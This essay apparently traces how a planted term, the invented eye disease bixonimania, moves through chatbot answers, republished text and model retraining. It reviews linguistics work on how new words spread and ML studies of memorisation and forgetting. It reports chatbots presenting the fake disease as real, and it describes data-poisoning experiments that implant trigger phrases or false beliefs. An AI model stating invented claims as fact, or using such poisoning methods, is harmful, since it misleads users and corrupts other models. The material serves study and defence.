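# How a planted term spreads through AI output and recursive retraining

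## What a planted term is and the loop that can carry it

A planted term is a new word, name or claim that somebody puts into public text on purpose, as a test, a promotion or a deception. The practice is older than chatbots. On April Fools' Day 2006, the medical journal BMJ printed a straight-faced description of "motivational deficiency disorder", a supposedly medical form of laziness, to draw attention to the marketing of diseases. Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on public text. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and people publish a lot of the output. A term on one web page can therefore turn up in a chatbot's answer, move from there to new pages, and end up in the training text of the next model. No study has yet followed a single planted term through this whole loop, though an invented eye disease called bixonimania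 has come fairly close.

### Bixonimania, 2024 to 2026

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made up the disease with her team. She had been teaching students where language models get their data, and she told Rachel Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (2026) that she wanted a clear case that would leave a trail through the whole system. The disease supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In a remark reprinted in La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026), she explained that its name was meant as a warning to any doctor, since "mania" is a psychiatric term and would not be used for an eye condition.

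The word "bixonimania" first appeared in March 2024, in posts on the blogging site Medium. A preprint, which is a paper put online before other scientists have reviewed it, followed on 26 April. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, looks like a normal medical paper, with a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 and an image classifier that is right 92% of the time. But its results section includes the statement "this entire paper is made up", and its funding note includes thanks to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The abstract has no such disclaimer, and the only clue in it is a "blue light" of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is really green to red. Another preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, went up on 6 May and advertised a trial "with an r-BS design".

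Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a Nature news feature, dates the first such answers to April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms seemed to match.

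In November 2024 the disease reached a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe pigmentation averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. The paper's discussion of screens included a sentence that called bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and cited the May preprint. Cureus retracted the paper sixteen months after publication, after Nature had asked about it. The newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania* (2026), gives the retraction date as 30 March 2026.

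ChatGPT was still giving inconsistent answers about bixonimania that same month. It described the term to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it presented the disease as real, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (2026).

### The loop in five steps

The path that a term like this could take has five steps:

1. Publication. Somebody puts the term on public pages. Seeding means doing this in many places, so that the term looks established or gets picked up. Osmanovic Thunström did very little of it and ran no campaign.
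2. Collection. A crawler, which is a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the page for later training, or a search engine finds it when a user asks something.
3. Model output. A model writes the term in an answer.
4. Republication. Somebody posts the answer, or text based on it, where crawlers and search engines can reach it.
5. Next training. Developers train a new model on text that includes the republished wording.

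A generation is one full round in which developers train a model, the model writes text, and that text enters the next model's training material. Text that a model wrote is synthetic text. Recursive retraining means training each generation partly or wholly on the synthetic text of earlier ones. Over time, this can remove rare wording, an effect researchers call model collapse. Republished text can also go directly into search results, and from there into new answers, without any training. That can take days, whereas the path through training takes at least months.

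### How a model comes to write a word

A model's corpus is the text its developers train it on. Much of that text comes from the web, and the source Osmanovic Thunström had in mind was Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007.

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens. Common words are usually one token each, while rare words fall into fragments. A word as new as bixonimania would have no token of its own. It might come apart as bix, on, im and ania (the exact cuts depend on the software), and a model can write it only by producing the fragments in order. The probability of the word is then a product of four probabilities, each of which depends on the text so far:

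P(bixonimania) = P(bix) × P(on | bix) × P(im | bix, on) × P(ania | bix, on, im)

The word "bixonimania" is much stronger evidence of uptake when it appears in reply to a description of sore eyes than in an answer to "what is bixonimania?" The question already puts the word's fragments in the model's input, where they are easy to copy. When the user types only symptoms, the model has to produce "bix" without that help.

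Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses selected material, such as good answers to sample questions or human ratings of the model's own answers. It makes a model that predicts web text behave like an assistant.

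The finished model does not look up a stored answer. It computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Then it repeats the process for the token after that. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

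Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an answer about bixonimania has a 60% chance of continuing with "real" and a 40% chance of continuing with "fake". At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, at 2 it becomes about 55 to 45, and as the temperature approaches zero the chance of "real" approaches 100%. With the 60 to 40 split, two people who ask the same question get opposite answers 48% of the time. ChatGPT's reversal in March 2026 may have been only random variation of this kind, though different search results or an update to the model would explain it just as well.

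Web search, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input, next to the user's question. The model uses both to write its answer. If the page containing a planted term disappears and nobody has copied it, later searches will not bring the term back, whereas a term learned in training can survive the deletion of every page that contained it. An invented word also has the least competition in search, because it creates a data void, a search topic on which little or no reliable text exists.

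### Did the chatbots learn the word or look it up?

Bixonimania's publication and its appearance in model output are both well documented. How the term got from one to the other is much less clear. This matters because the term has gone through training only if it entered a model's weights.

The dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from search rather than pretraining. The April preprint came out on the 26th, so any answer from that month either followed it by four days at most or relied on the blog posts alone. Developers normally finish collecting a model's pretraining text months before they release the model, so a chatbot that was publicly available in April 2024 is unlikely to have had a blog post from March in that text.

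The wording of the answers is limited evidence of where they came from. Copilot could have improvised its line about an intriguing and rare condition from the name alone. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence, since nobody could guess that from the name, but Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the questions were already about eyelid colour and blue light. The strongest evidence comes from Perplexity, an AI search engine. La Nación reports that it gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, the same figure as in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*. A number that specific almost certainly comes from the planted text, but a model could have picked it up from either a search result or its training data.

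Osmanovic Thunström also tried a harder test, in which the user describes symptoms without naming the disease. She told Feltman that the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, it went through other conditions before reaching bixonimania. The chatbot introduced the word itself, but only after a good deal of steering. She did not say how many such conversations she held or how often the word appeared, so there is no rate to compare with other results.

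By 2025 and 2026 both routes were open, since the preprints had been online long enough to enter a new model's corpus. Osmanovic Thunström mentions training data and live internet access without separating them. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in a public log of AI incidents, attributes the false answers to training data but gives no evidence. It would not be hard to test which route the information took. One could give the same model the symptoms with search on and then off, or compare a model whose corpus closed before March 2024 with a later one. None of the published accounts describes such a comparison.

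The evidence for republication is mixed. Banchhor and her co-authors put the disease into a journal that crawlers and search engines can reach, but they cite the preprint, not a chatbot. They may have found the preprint through an AI tool, as Osmanovic Thunström suspects of researchers who cite papers they haven't read, or by typing "periorbital" and "blue light" into an ordinary search engine. If they used a search engine, the word passed from one human text to another without a model. The OECD entry is a clearer example of this step. Its summary of the affair, which is labeled "AI generated", puts synthetic text containing the word bixonimania on a public website, although it correctly calls the disease fictitious.

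There is no evidence for the last step. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, which is plausible, but the published accounts include no measurements from before and after the citation. No one has shown that a later model learned the word from text generated by an earlier model.

### The word and what people claim about it

"Planted term" covers both words and claims, but the claims attached to a word can change while the word stays the same. Bixonimania has kept its spelling through two years of copying, but its meaning has varied. In the April preprint, it is a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink. Banchhor and colleagues described it as a form of periorbital melanosis, which they define by brown or dark brown patches. In May 2026, according to aicentral, a viral thread included the claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40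 million people with it. That number came from OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

Some apparent changes are harmless. The nursing website Nurse.org reports in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* that Perplexity gave a figure of 90,000 sufferers worldwide. This looks like a garbled version of one in 90,000, but the two figures happen to agree, because one in 90,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people is 90,000.

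The split matters to anyone measuring spread. After Nature exposed the hoax, news sites around the world printed the word, and it got a Wikipedia article. A count of its appearances would have gone up just as people were learning that the disease was fake. The idea that screens turn eyelids pink could also spread without the name, and a search for the name would miss it.

### Planted, mistaken or invented by a model

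Some new terms in the loop are planted, such as bixonimania and "Glorbo", an invented name that a publication took up and embellished (L'Indipendente's *Bixonimania*, 2026). Others begin as errors. The 1934 edition of Webster's New International Dictionary defined "dord" as density because somebody had misfiled a slip that gave "D or d" as an abbreviation for density. Models also make things up without any planted source. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* cites a report by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, that chatbots have invented body parts.

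A term's origin affects how easily it can be traced. Whoever plants a word knows the date and the original pages, which is why planting makes a good experiment. Nobody keeps such a record for a mistake, and the early copies may be gone by the time someone notices it. A term invented by a model enters the loop at the output step, so there is no earlier page to find. Because one model answers many people, it may produce the same term for unconnected users. If they publish it, the result can look a lot like deliberate planting.

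## How new words take hold among people

Linguists were studying how new words spread long before chatbots were writing text. Their evidence comes from what people write in books, newspapers and online forums. It applies to the loop's publication and republication steps, where people choose what to post.

When a new word replaces an old one, its share of use tends to follow an S-curve. Growth is slow at first, speeds up until both words are common, and slows again as the old word disappears. Blythe (2015), in *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change*, uses the example of what Canadians call a sofa. A survey asked speakers of different ages and treated the older ones as a record of the past. The traditional word was "chesterfield". Judging by the oldest speakers, "sofa" looked like the probable successor, but "couch" was growing faster and won. In the curves that Blythe fitted to the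 survey, each word i has a starting frequency f_i and a growth rate s_i, and the shares add up to 1:

x_i(t) = f_i e^(s_i t) / Σ_j f_j e^(s_j t)

The word with the highest growth rate eventually becomes the most common, however rare it is at the start. A word that starts with a 1% share and grows at a rate 0.1 a year higher than its only rival overtakes it after about 46 years.

### Outside push and copying

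The curve describes what happens without explaining why people switch. The Bass model, which dates from 1969 and is a standard model of how innovations spread, allows for two reasons. If ρ is the share of people who have already adopted the word, then

dρ/dt = (a + bρ)(1 − ρ)

The last factor is the share of people who could still switch. The outside push, a, covers influences such as advertising or an official ruling, and it doesn't depend on how many people already use the word. Copying, b, is multiplied by ρ because there is more to copy as more people use the word. If a is zero, adoption follows a symmetrical S-curve. If b is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day.

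*Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues, 2014) fits this model to spelling changes in Google's collection of scanned books. It measures each new form's local share, which is how often writers used the form out of all the times they could have. Local share is a better measure of adoption than plain frequency, which can rise just because a topic is in the news.

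Their clearest case of an outside push is German spelling. A 1996 reform replaced "ß" with "ss" after short vowels, and the best fit was a = 0.229 per year and b = 0, so the remaining share of the old spelling fell by about a fifth each year from the start. The fit for a 1901 reform was almost the same. Schools had to follow the 1996 rules whether or not people liked them, and six years later 77% of Germans still did not consider the reform sensible.

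By contrast, writers gradually settled on "Kolmogorov" over "Kolmogoroff" and "Kolmogorow", and the fitted push for Russian names of this kind in Latin letters was zero. Official systems for writing Russian names existed, but the change began around 1900 and the first international agreement came in 1950, so the agreements can't have started it. Most of the English verbs that were becoming regular, such as "spilled" for "spilt", also fitted copying better. "Wake" was an exception, and the data on "cleave" were too noisy to decide.

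How much of a change is due to each force? Somebody who switches when the share of adopters is ρ does so under a total pressure of a + bρ, of which a comes from outside. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues therefore credit the outside push with a/(a + bρ) of that person's adoption. The average over everyone, from the first adopter to the last, is the exogenous share:

G = ∫₀¹ a/(a + bρ) dρ = (a/b) ln((a + b)/a)

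If the push (a) and copying (b) are equally strong, the exogenous share G is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is more than half because the first adopters have nobody to copy, so the push accounts for all of their adoptions, and it still accounts for half of the last one. Copying has to be about 2.5 times as strong as the push before each accounts for half of all adoptions. For "spilled", with a = 0.001 and b = 0.030, G is only about a tenth.

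The formula assumes that everyone is equally easy to win over, that nobody goes back to the old form, that everyone eventually switches, and that the outside push stays constant. The last assumption is false for a publicity campaign that stops after a month. The second and third are false for a fad, because some people drop it and others never take it up.

The researchers also tested their estimates on simulated networks, where they could calculate the right answer. In one simulation, the true exogenous share was 0.397. Fitting the Bass curve gave 0.415, and a more flexible method, which estimates the strength of adoption from the slope of the curve at each point, gave 0.400. In another simulation, people ignored their contacts until half of those contacts had switched. The true value was 0.347, the Bass fit gave 0.314, and the flexible method gave 0.352. A cruder test compared how well a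 pure push curve and a pure copying curve fitted the data. It favored the push curve almost with certainty in both simulations and was wrong both times. On real books, the flexible method did worse than the Bass fit because it relies on year-to-year differences, which are noisy.

### Copying alone does not make a word grow

In the Bass model, users of the old word copy users of the new one, but never the reverse, so the new word has a built-in advantage.

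Blythe models the case without that advantage, where speakers repeat each word in proportion to how often they hear it. The expected share of a new word then stays constant, no matter who talks to whom, but the actual share fluctuates by chance, which is called neutral drift. Of four simulated words that started at 5%, three died out and the fourth was still fluctuating at the end. The fluctuations are smaller in larger communities, so drift is too slow to explain quick changes among many speakers.

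Influential early users can make a word grow, but they tend to make it grow too soon. If others give these users more attention than they get back, the word rises at once instead of starting slowly. A slow start would require each group of followers to be exponentially larger than the one before, and Blythe knows of no population with this structure. A habit of going along with the majority also works against a new word until the word reaches 50%.

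A preference for the word itself reliably produces the S-curve. This is selection, a change in a term's share because some step favours or disfavours it. People might prefer the word because those who use it have prestige, or because they feel it is becoming more popular, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

### What total counts can hide

It gets harder still when the only data is a total count for a rare word. In the model in *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026), people can drop a word as well as adopt it. While the word is rare, its growth within a community depends only on the difference between the two rates. A word that people adopt at a rate of 0.5 a year and drop at 0.4 grows just like one that they adopt at 0.2 and drop at 0.1. The first is a fad with constant turnover and the second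 has a small, loyal following, but their counts look the same. Spread between communities doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a change in the strength of contact can cancel out the difference.

Area and colleagues then tested several models of spread on 144 new words in the Spanish-language press of five countries, using the counts in four countries to predict those in the fifth. A much simpler model, in which each word has a constant rate of use, beat the main spread models on 84 to 94% of the words. They say their data were too thin to show spread by contact, and that the result is not evidence against it.

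I would expect the same problem with most planted terms.

The German and Russian spellings are common and each has an obvious rival, so their curves are very informative. A planted term usually starts out rare and, if it names something that doesn't exist, has no rival to take usage from.

### Many users or many contexts

A word can be frequent because many people use it or because a few people use it constantly. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, separated the two with a measure of social dissemination:

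D^U = U / Ũ, where Ũ = Σ_i (1 − e^(−f m_i))

U is the number of people who used the word at least once, and Ũ is the number expected if everyone used it at the same rate. In the formula, f is the word's share of all text and m_i is the number of words person i wrote. Suppose 1,000 people write 1,000 words each, and one word in a thousand is "gnome". About 632 of them would be expected to use it. If only 316 did, D^U, the ratio of U to Ũ, is 0.5. In half a year of posts to a forum about the Linux operating system, "thanks" and "redhat" each appeared about 4,100 times, but D^U was 1.19 for "thanks" and 0.75 for "redhat".

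The data came from posts between the 1990s and 2008 in two groups, one about Linux and one about hip-hop, on Usenet, a system of discussion forums older than the web. Words with a D^U of 0.4 tended to become less frequent over the next two years, while words with a D^U of 1 tended to hold steady or become more frequent. This pattern held in every pair of periods. Spread over users predicted how a word's frequency would change better than spread over discussion threads did, and both were much better predictors than frequency itself.

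Names of products and public figures did not follow this pattern. "Gnome", a desktop program for Linux, had a D^U of only 0.46 while its use was rising, which should have been a bad sign. But a small number of people kept bringing in news from outside the group. Slang such as "lol" and "prolly" started from a wider base of users. Altmann and colleagues interpret this as a difference between outside events and imitation within the group, much like a and b in the Bass model. This difference is one reason dissemination might help detect seeding.

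Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, ran a larger test on 1.6 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, posted between June 2013 and May 2016. They added a second measure, linguistic dissemination, which is about the phrases a word appears in:

D^L = C − C̃

C is the logarithm of the number of different three-word sequences that contain the word. In "that's cool af haha", the slang word "af" appears in three: "that's cool af", "cool af haha", and "af haha" followed by the end of the comment. Frequent words tend to appear in more sequences, so C is compared with C̃, the value expected from the word's frequency. A positive D^L means the word appears in more different sequences than its frequency would suggest.

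Stewart and Eisenstein picked out 1,120 nonstandard words that were growing in use, such as "tbh" and "lmao", and 530 that had grown and then declined, such as "rekd" and "wot". They drew equal numbers from both lists, so a random guess would be right half the time. A word in the lowest tenth for linguistic dissemination had less than a 40% chance of being a growing word, compared with almost 70% in the highest tenth. Use across many subreddits, Reddit's communities, raised the chance to 60% at most, and use by many users or in many threads had less effect. Low linguistic dissemination was also the best early sign that a word would start to decline.

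The results look more modest when the question is how much a growing word will grow. This table gives the share of the variation in frequency change that each earlier measurement explained:

| Earlier measurement | Change over 12 months | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10.8% | 21.4% |
| Linguistic dissemination | 0.58% | 1.29% |
| Spread over users | 0.31% | 0.40% |
| Spread over threads | 0.25% | 0.27% |
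| Spread over subreddits | 0.12% | 0.29% |

Of the five measurements, frequency is by far the strongest predictor of how much a word changed. Words that started out rare often changed most, so common words did not have an advantage. Together, the five measurements explain less than a quarter of the variation.

The findings that users mattered so much on Usenet and so little on Reddit are less contradictory than they seem. The Usenet study covered nearly the whole vocabulary, including names, whereas the Reddit study left out names and standard words because outside events might drive their use. Each Usenet group was also a single forum, while a word on Reddit can have users in a hundred subreddits whose members never meet. Finally, the table covers only words that were already growing, so it can't show whether wide use separates growing words from those that fail.

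Appearing in varied contexts may not help a new word spread right away. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, used a language model to find slang in 54 subreddits and counted each term's new users in the following month. Terms that appeared in more varied contexts gained fewer new users at first, though most of this disadvantage faded over longer periods. Perhaps a word is harder to learn when every example is different. However, the list of terms came from glossaries that moderators had written, so most of the words had already succeeded.

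### Why most coinages fail

Successful words are easy to study because they are still around. The American linguist Allan Metcalf also looked at the failures. In 1990 the American Dialect Society chose "bushlips", meaning insincere political talk, as its word of the year, and it soon vanished. Metcalf's book *Predicting New Words* (2002) gives five criteria for survival, which Planet Word's *Words & Language* lists under the acronym FUDGE:

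- Frequency of use.
- Unobtrusiveness: the word does not draw attention to itself as new or clever.
- Diversity of users and situations.
- Generation of other forms and meanings, as when a noun also becomes a verb.
- Endurance of the concept that the word refers to.

Metcalf scores a word from 0 to 2 on each criterion and adds up the scores. Surprisingly, the second criterion favours words that don't stand out. In an interview with Arditti and Skirble, Metcalf calls the most successful new words "stealth words", because people pick them up without noticing that they are new. "Schmoozeoisie", a clever word for people who talk for a living, didn't catch on. Filling a gap in the language doesn't help a word much either, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Predicting New Words* (2002). Planet Word uses the third criterion to explain why organised campaigns for a word usually fail: they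 don't reach enough different people in enough different situations.

The scale is a set of sensible observations more than a tested theory. Frequency and diversity are partly just descriptions of success, so a high score on them may come too late to predict anything. There is also some evidence against unobtrusiveness. *A Model of Attitudinal Reasons for Neologism Use* (2025)

 reports on surveys that asked people whether they would use blends such as "cruffin" (a croissant crossed with a muffin) and "glampsite", and why. About 40% of the reasons concerned relevance to people's lives, 37% concerned clarity, and 20% concerned humour or creativity. In *A Model of Attitudinal Reasons for Neologism Use*, all three qualities had some bearing on whether people wanted to use a word, so being funny can help. But saying that one would use a word is a long way from still using it ten years later.

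### Weak ties and central users

A new word also needs a route from one group to another. In the classic account, by the sociolinguists James and Lesley Milroy, new words enter a group through acquaintances, or "weak ties", and close-knit members then spread them within the group. Acquaintances connect separate groups, while close friends mostly know the same people and discourage changes in each other's speech. The Milroys used this to explain why Icelandic has changed so little since the thirteenth century while English has changed a great deal. William Labov's studies in New York and Philadelphia suggested instead that popular people with strong local networks lead such changes.

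Online data support parts of both accounts. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *The Road to Success*, followed about 8,000 cases in which a slang term entered one of 20 subreddits. They measured the strength of a tie by how many contacts two users had in common. The users who introduced terms had many contacts, but their ties were weak. Users with strong ties then helped the terms spread. Most terms stayed rare or disappeared.

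Wang and colleagues found a similar split between the users best placed to spread a term and those who adopt it soonest. A term gained more new users when its current users formed bridges between parts of the community, and fewer when they had many direct contacts. But bridging users took longer to adopt terms themselves, while well-connected users adopted them sooner.

*The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change* (Zhu and Jurgens, 2021) tracked some 80,000 internet words in 4,420 subreddits. Larger communities took in more new words and kept them longer, and so did communities with denser connections, fewer isolated clusters and more outside contacts. This community-level result for dense connections conflicts with the Milroys' classic theory, which would predict that they hold new words back. One possible reason is that a dense subreddit is still mostly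 a network of strangers, unlike a neighbourhood in Belfast.

People pick up new words from their contacts, but they also choose words that suit who they are. *Networks and Identity Drive Geographic Properties of the Diffusion of Linguistic Innovation* (2022) compares models of how new words spread on Twitter, with and without social identity. Words spread between urban counties through weak ties, while shared identity helped them spread through strong ties between rural counties.

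### Which findings should apply to models

These studies measured people, so applying them to language models requires inference. The distinction between an outside push and copying should still be useful, because it depends on where new uses come from, not on who writes them. Linguistic dissemination may well matter for models too, because a term that appears in many different phrases becomes a likely continuation in more contexts. The early disadvantage that Wang and colleagues found might also apply, but nobody has tested either idea by following a planted term through repeated cycles of AI output and retraining.

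The findings about identity should carry over to models much less. A person may write "prolly" to sound like part of a group, or avoid "schmoozeoisie" for fear of sounding silly. A model has neither motive, and picks up people's habits only through its training text and the user's prompt. In the spring of 2024, hardly anyone used "bixonimania" and it referred to nothing real, so it would have scored close to zero on Metcalf's scale. Chatbots were still writing it within weeks.

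The number of writers also matters. In Blythe's model, chance preferences largely cancel out in a big community because each speaker's are different. If one model writes for millions of people, its quirks are the same in every conversation and do not cancel out. An update that makes the model favour a term would reach them all at once, which would look like a sudden outside push in a count of public text.

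Chatbot output would also distort D^U, the measure of social dissemination. If 500 people post a chatbot's answers under their own names, D^U counts 500 users of the word, although the word came from a single model. But those people still chose to post the answers, and embarrassment, identity and weak ties can stop a word at that step.

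## How a model learns a rare term from its training text

Training adjusts a model's weights towards every word in the corpus, planted or not, whereas a person can reject a new word because it sounds silly. It is still unclear how far each adjustment goes and how long it lasts. The evidence covers the loop's collection and training steps, and most of it comes from experiments in which researchers added invented text to a corpus and then tested the model without web search.

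"Learning a term" can mean three different things:

- Recognition: somebody asks about the term by name, and the model's answer contains what the planted text said about it.
- Unprompted use: the user describes the subject without the name, and the model writes the name.
- Leakage: the model writes the term in answers where it doesn't belong.

A model can show one of these without the others, and the experiments differ in which one they measured.

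### What gets into the training text

Before training, developers clean the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a typical cleaned corpus of Common Crawl pages, which other researchers had filtered for quality and deduplicated.

Deduplication removes repeated text, so it can turn a thousand copies of the same press release into a single exposure. It works on whole documents or long passages, so it doesn't remove a word that a thousand people use in pages of their own. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, note that most developers compare only whole documents. Passage-level deduplication takes a lot of computation across terabytes of text, and some evidence suggests that it makes models worse at certain tasks.

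Quality filters remove pages that look like junk. Some apply simple rules, and others use a small language model to measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a page of L tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_L,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p_i)

One strange word makes little difference to this average. If a page of 500 tokens has a perplexity of 20, adding a coined word whose four fragments have a combined probability of one in ten trillion raises it to about 21. Meeus and colleagues found that neither rules nor perplexity filters affected their planted text, some of which was much harder to predict than ordinary prose. A filter could still drop a page for other reasons, and developers filter every new corpus, so a term has to get through again in each generation.

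Wei and colleagues inserted their test texts after this cleaning, as researchers do in most such experiments, so their counts are of exposures during training. The same number of published pages could produce far fewer exposures.

### From fragments to a word

A coined word enters training as a string of fragments, such as bix, on, im and ania. At each position in the text, the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next, and the training program tries to reduce the loss, −ln p. The effect on the score z_i of each possible token depends on the slope

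∂(−ln p)/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. The program moves against the slope, so the correct token gets an upward push of 1 − p and every other token gets a small push down. A fragment that the model thought almost impossible gets nearly the full push. One that it already predicted with 99% probability gets a hundredth of that.

However, the program can change the scores only by changing the weights, which also produce the scores for all other text. So training on a single sentence can affect answers on other subjects, and later training on other subjects can gradually erase what the model learned from that sentence.

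Some fragments are harder to learn than others. Very few words begin with "bix", so once the model has written it, the rest may follow easily. If the three later fragments have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 after training, the model completes the word 68% of the time. But if it writes "bix" in only one of every 10,000 answers to a description of sore eyes, the whole word appears in about 7 of every 100,000 answers. A user who types the name supplies the fragment that the model is unlikely to produce, which is one reason models recognize a term before they use it unprompted.

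Word order matters too, because the model predicts each token only from the text before it. Training on "Bixonimania causes sore eyes" makes the model more likely to produce "sore eyes" after the name, but has much less effect on how likely it is to produce the name after a description of sore eyes.

### Gaining and forgetting a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model learns from each exposure to new information. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved at different points in training. GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. The researchers resumed OLMo's pretraining from three of the saved copies and added the passages to the training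 text. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in the same words, and forty ten times in different paraphrases. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

At every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some were taken directly from the passages, some were rewordings, and some combined facts from several sentences.

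The probability jumped after each exposure and then started to fall. The next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, so the gains added up. Sentences taken straight from the passages gained most, and combined facts gained least. The model with 7 billion parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers) gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the same model at 170 billion.

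To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues tracked R, the share of the peak gain in log-probability that was still there t steps later. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

ΔR ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for exact sentences from the identical copies, so the model lost a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Because R is on a logarithmic scale, losing half the gain turns a hundredfold increase in probability into a tenfold one.

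With paraphrases, a was 0.21. Identical copies produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at about the same level. Chang and colleagues think this helps explain why deduplication improves models. Late in pretraining, however, the model forgot combined facts somewhat faster after paraphrases than after copies.

If forgetting continues along the same line, R eventually reaches zero. For exact sentences, the fitted line reaches zero after about 105 billion further tokens with identical copies and about 230 billion with paraphrases. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. The model would never accumulate knowledge of a fact that appears less often, however long training continued, because it would lose each gain before the next exposure. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, one exposure every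 105 billion tokens is about 140 occurrences.

That number is very rough. The researchers followed the models for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the exposures ended, so the threshold lies far beyond anything they observed. It also depends on the training set-up. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the line for identical copies reached zero after about 3 billion tokens. The researchers also measured probabilities without having the models write answers, so a fact could become much more probable and still be too improbable to appear in an answer.

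### Does a larger corpus drown out a term?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behavior stays about the same as the corpus grows. A learnability threshold suggests instead that a bigger corpus needs more copies, since a fixed number would be spread more thinly. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included in each corpus a small number of documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. 100 documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

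The experiments tested a triggered behaviour. Learning to write nonsense after a phrase doesn't involve learning a claim, and nothing in ordinary text contradicts the connection between that phrase and gibberish. A planted claim about cakes or gravity, however, competes with everything else in the training text on the subject. The count of 250 may therefore be a poor guide to how many documents it would take to get a model to repeat a claim.

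In a related experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, but further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the effect.

Wei and colleagues did find dilution in larger corpora. They trained matching pairs of models that differed only in whether the corpus contained certain inserted texts, including book passages, test questions and biographies filled in from a database. They randomly chose which texts to insert and whether each appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Some models trained on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on the smaller corpus. They trained six more models with the texts inserted at different phases of pretraining, and these models could forget texts that did not appear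 again later.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Souly and colleagues' largest run spread 250 documents across 260 billion tokens, or about one every billion tokens. That is far more frequent than Chang and colleagues' estimated threshold, so the model would have had little time to forget between documents. In 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, and nobody has tested that. The studies also measured different things. Souly and colleagues checked whether an effect passed a certain level, and with 250 documents every model finished far above it, so they could have missed some dilution. Testing whether a model has memorised a passage word for word can detect smaller differences.

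Developers usually shuffle the corpus, so a page from 2006 can come up on the last day of training. The forgetting results therefore don't mean that a model forgets old web pages first.

### False claims with a warning label

Using a false claim to solve a problem takes deeper learning than recognising a name. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. They took Llama 3.3 70B, already trained as a chat model, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 model-written documents that treated one false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

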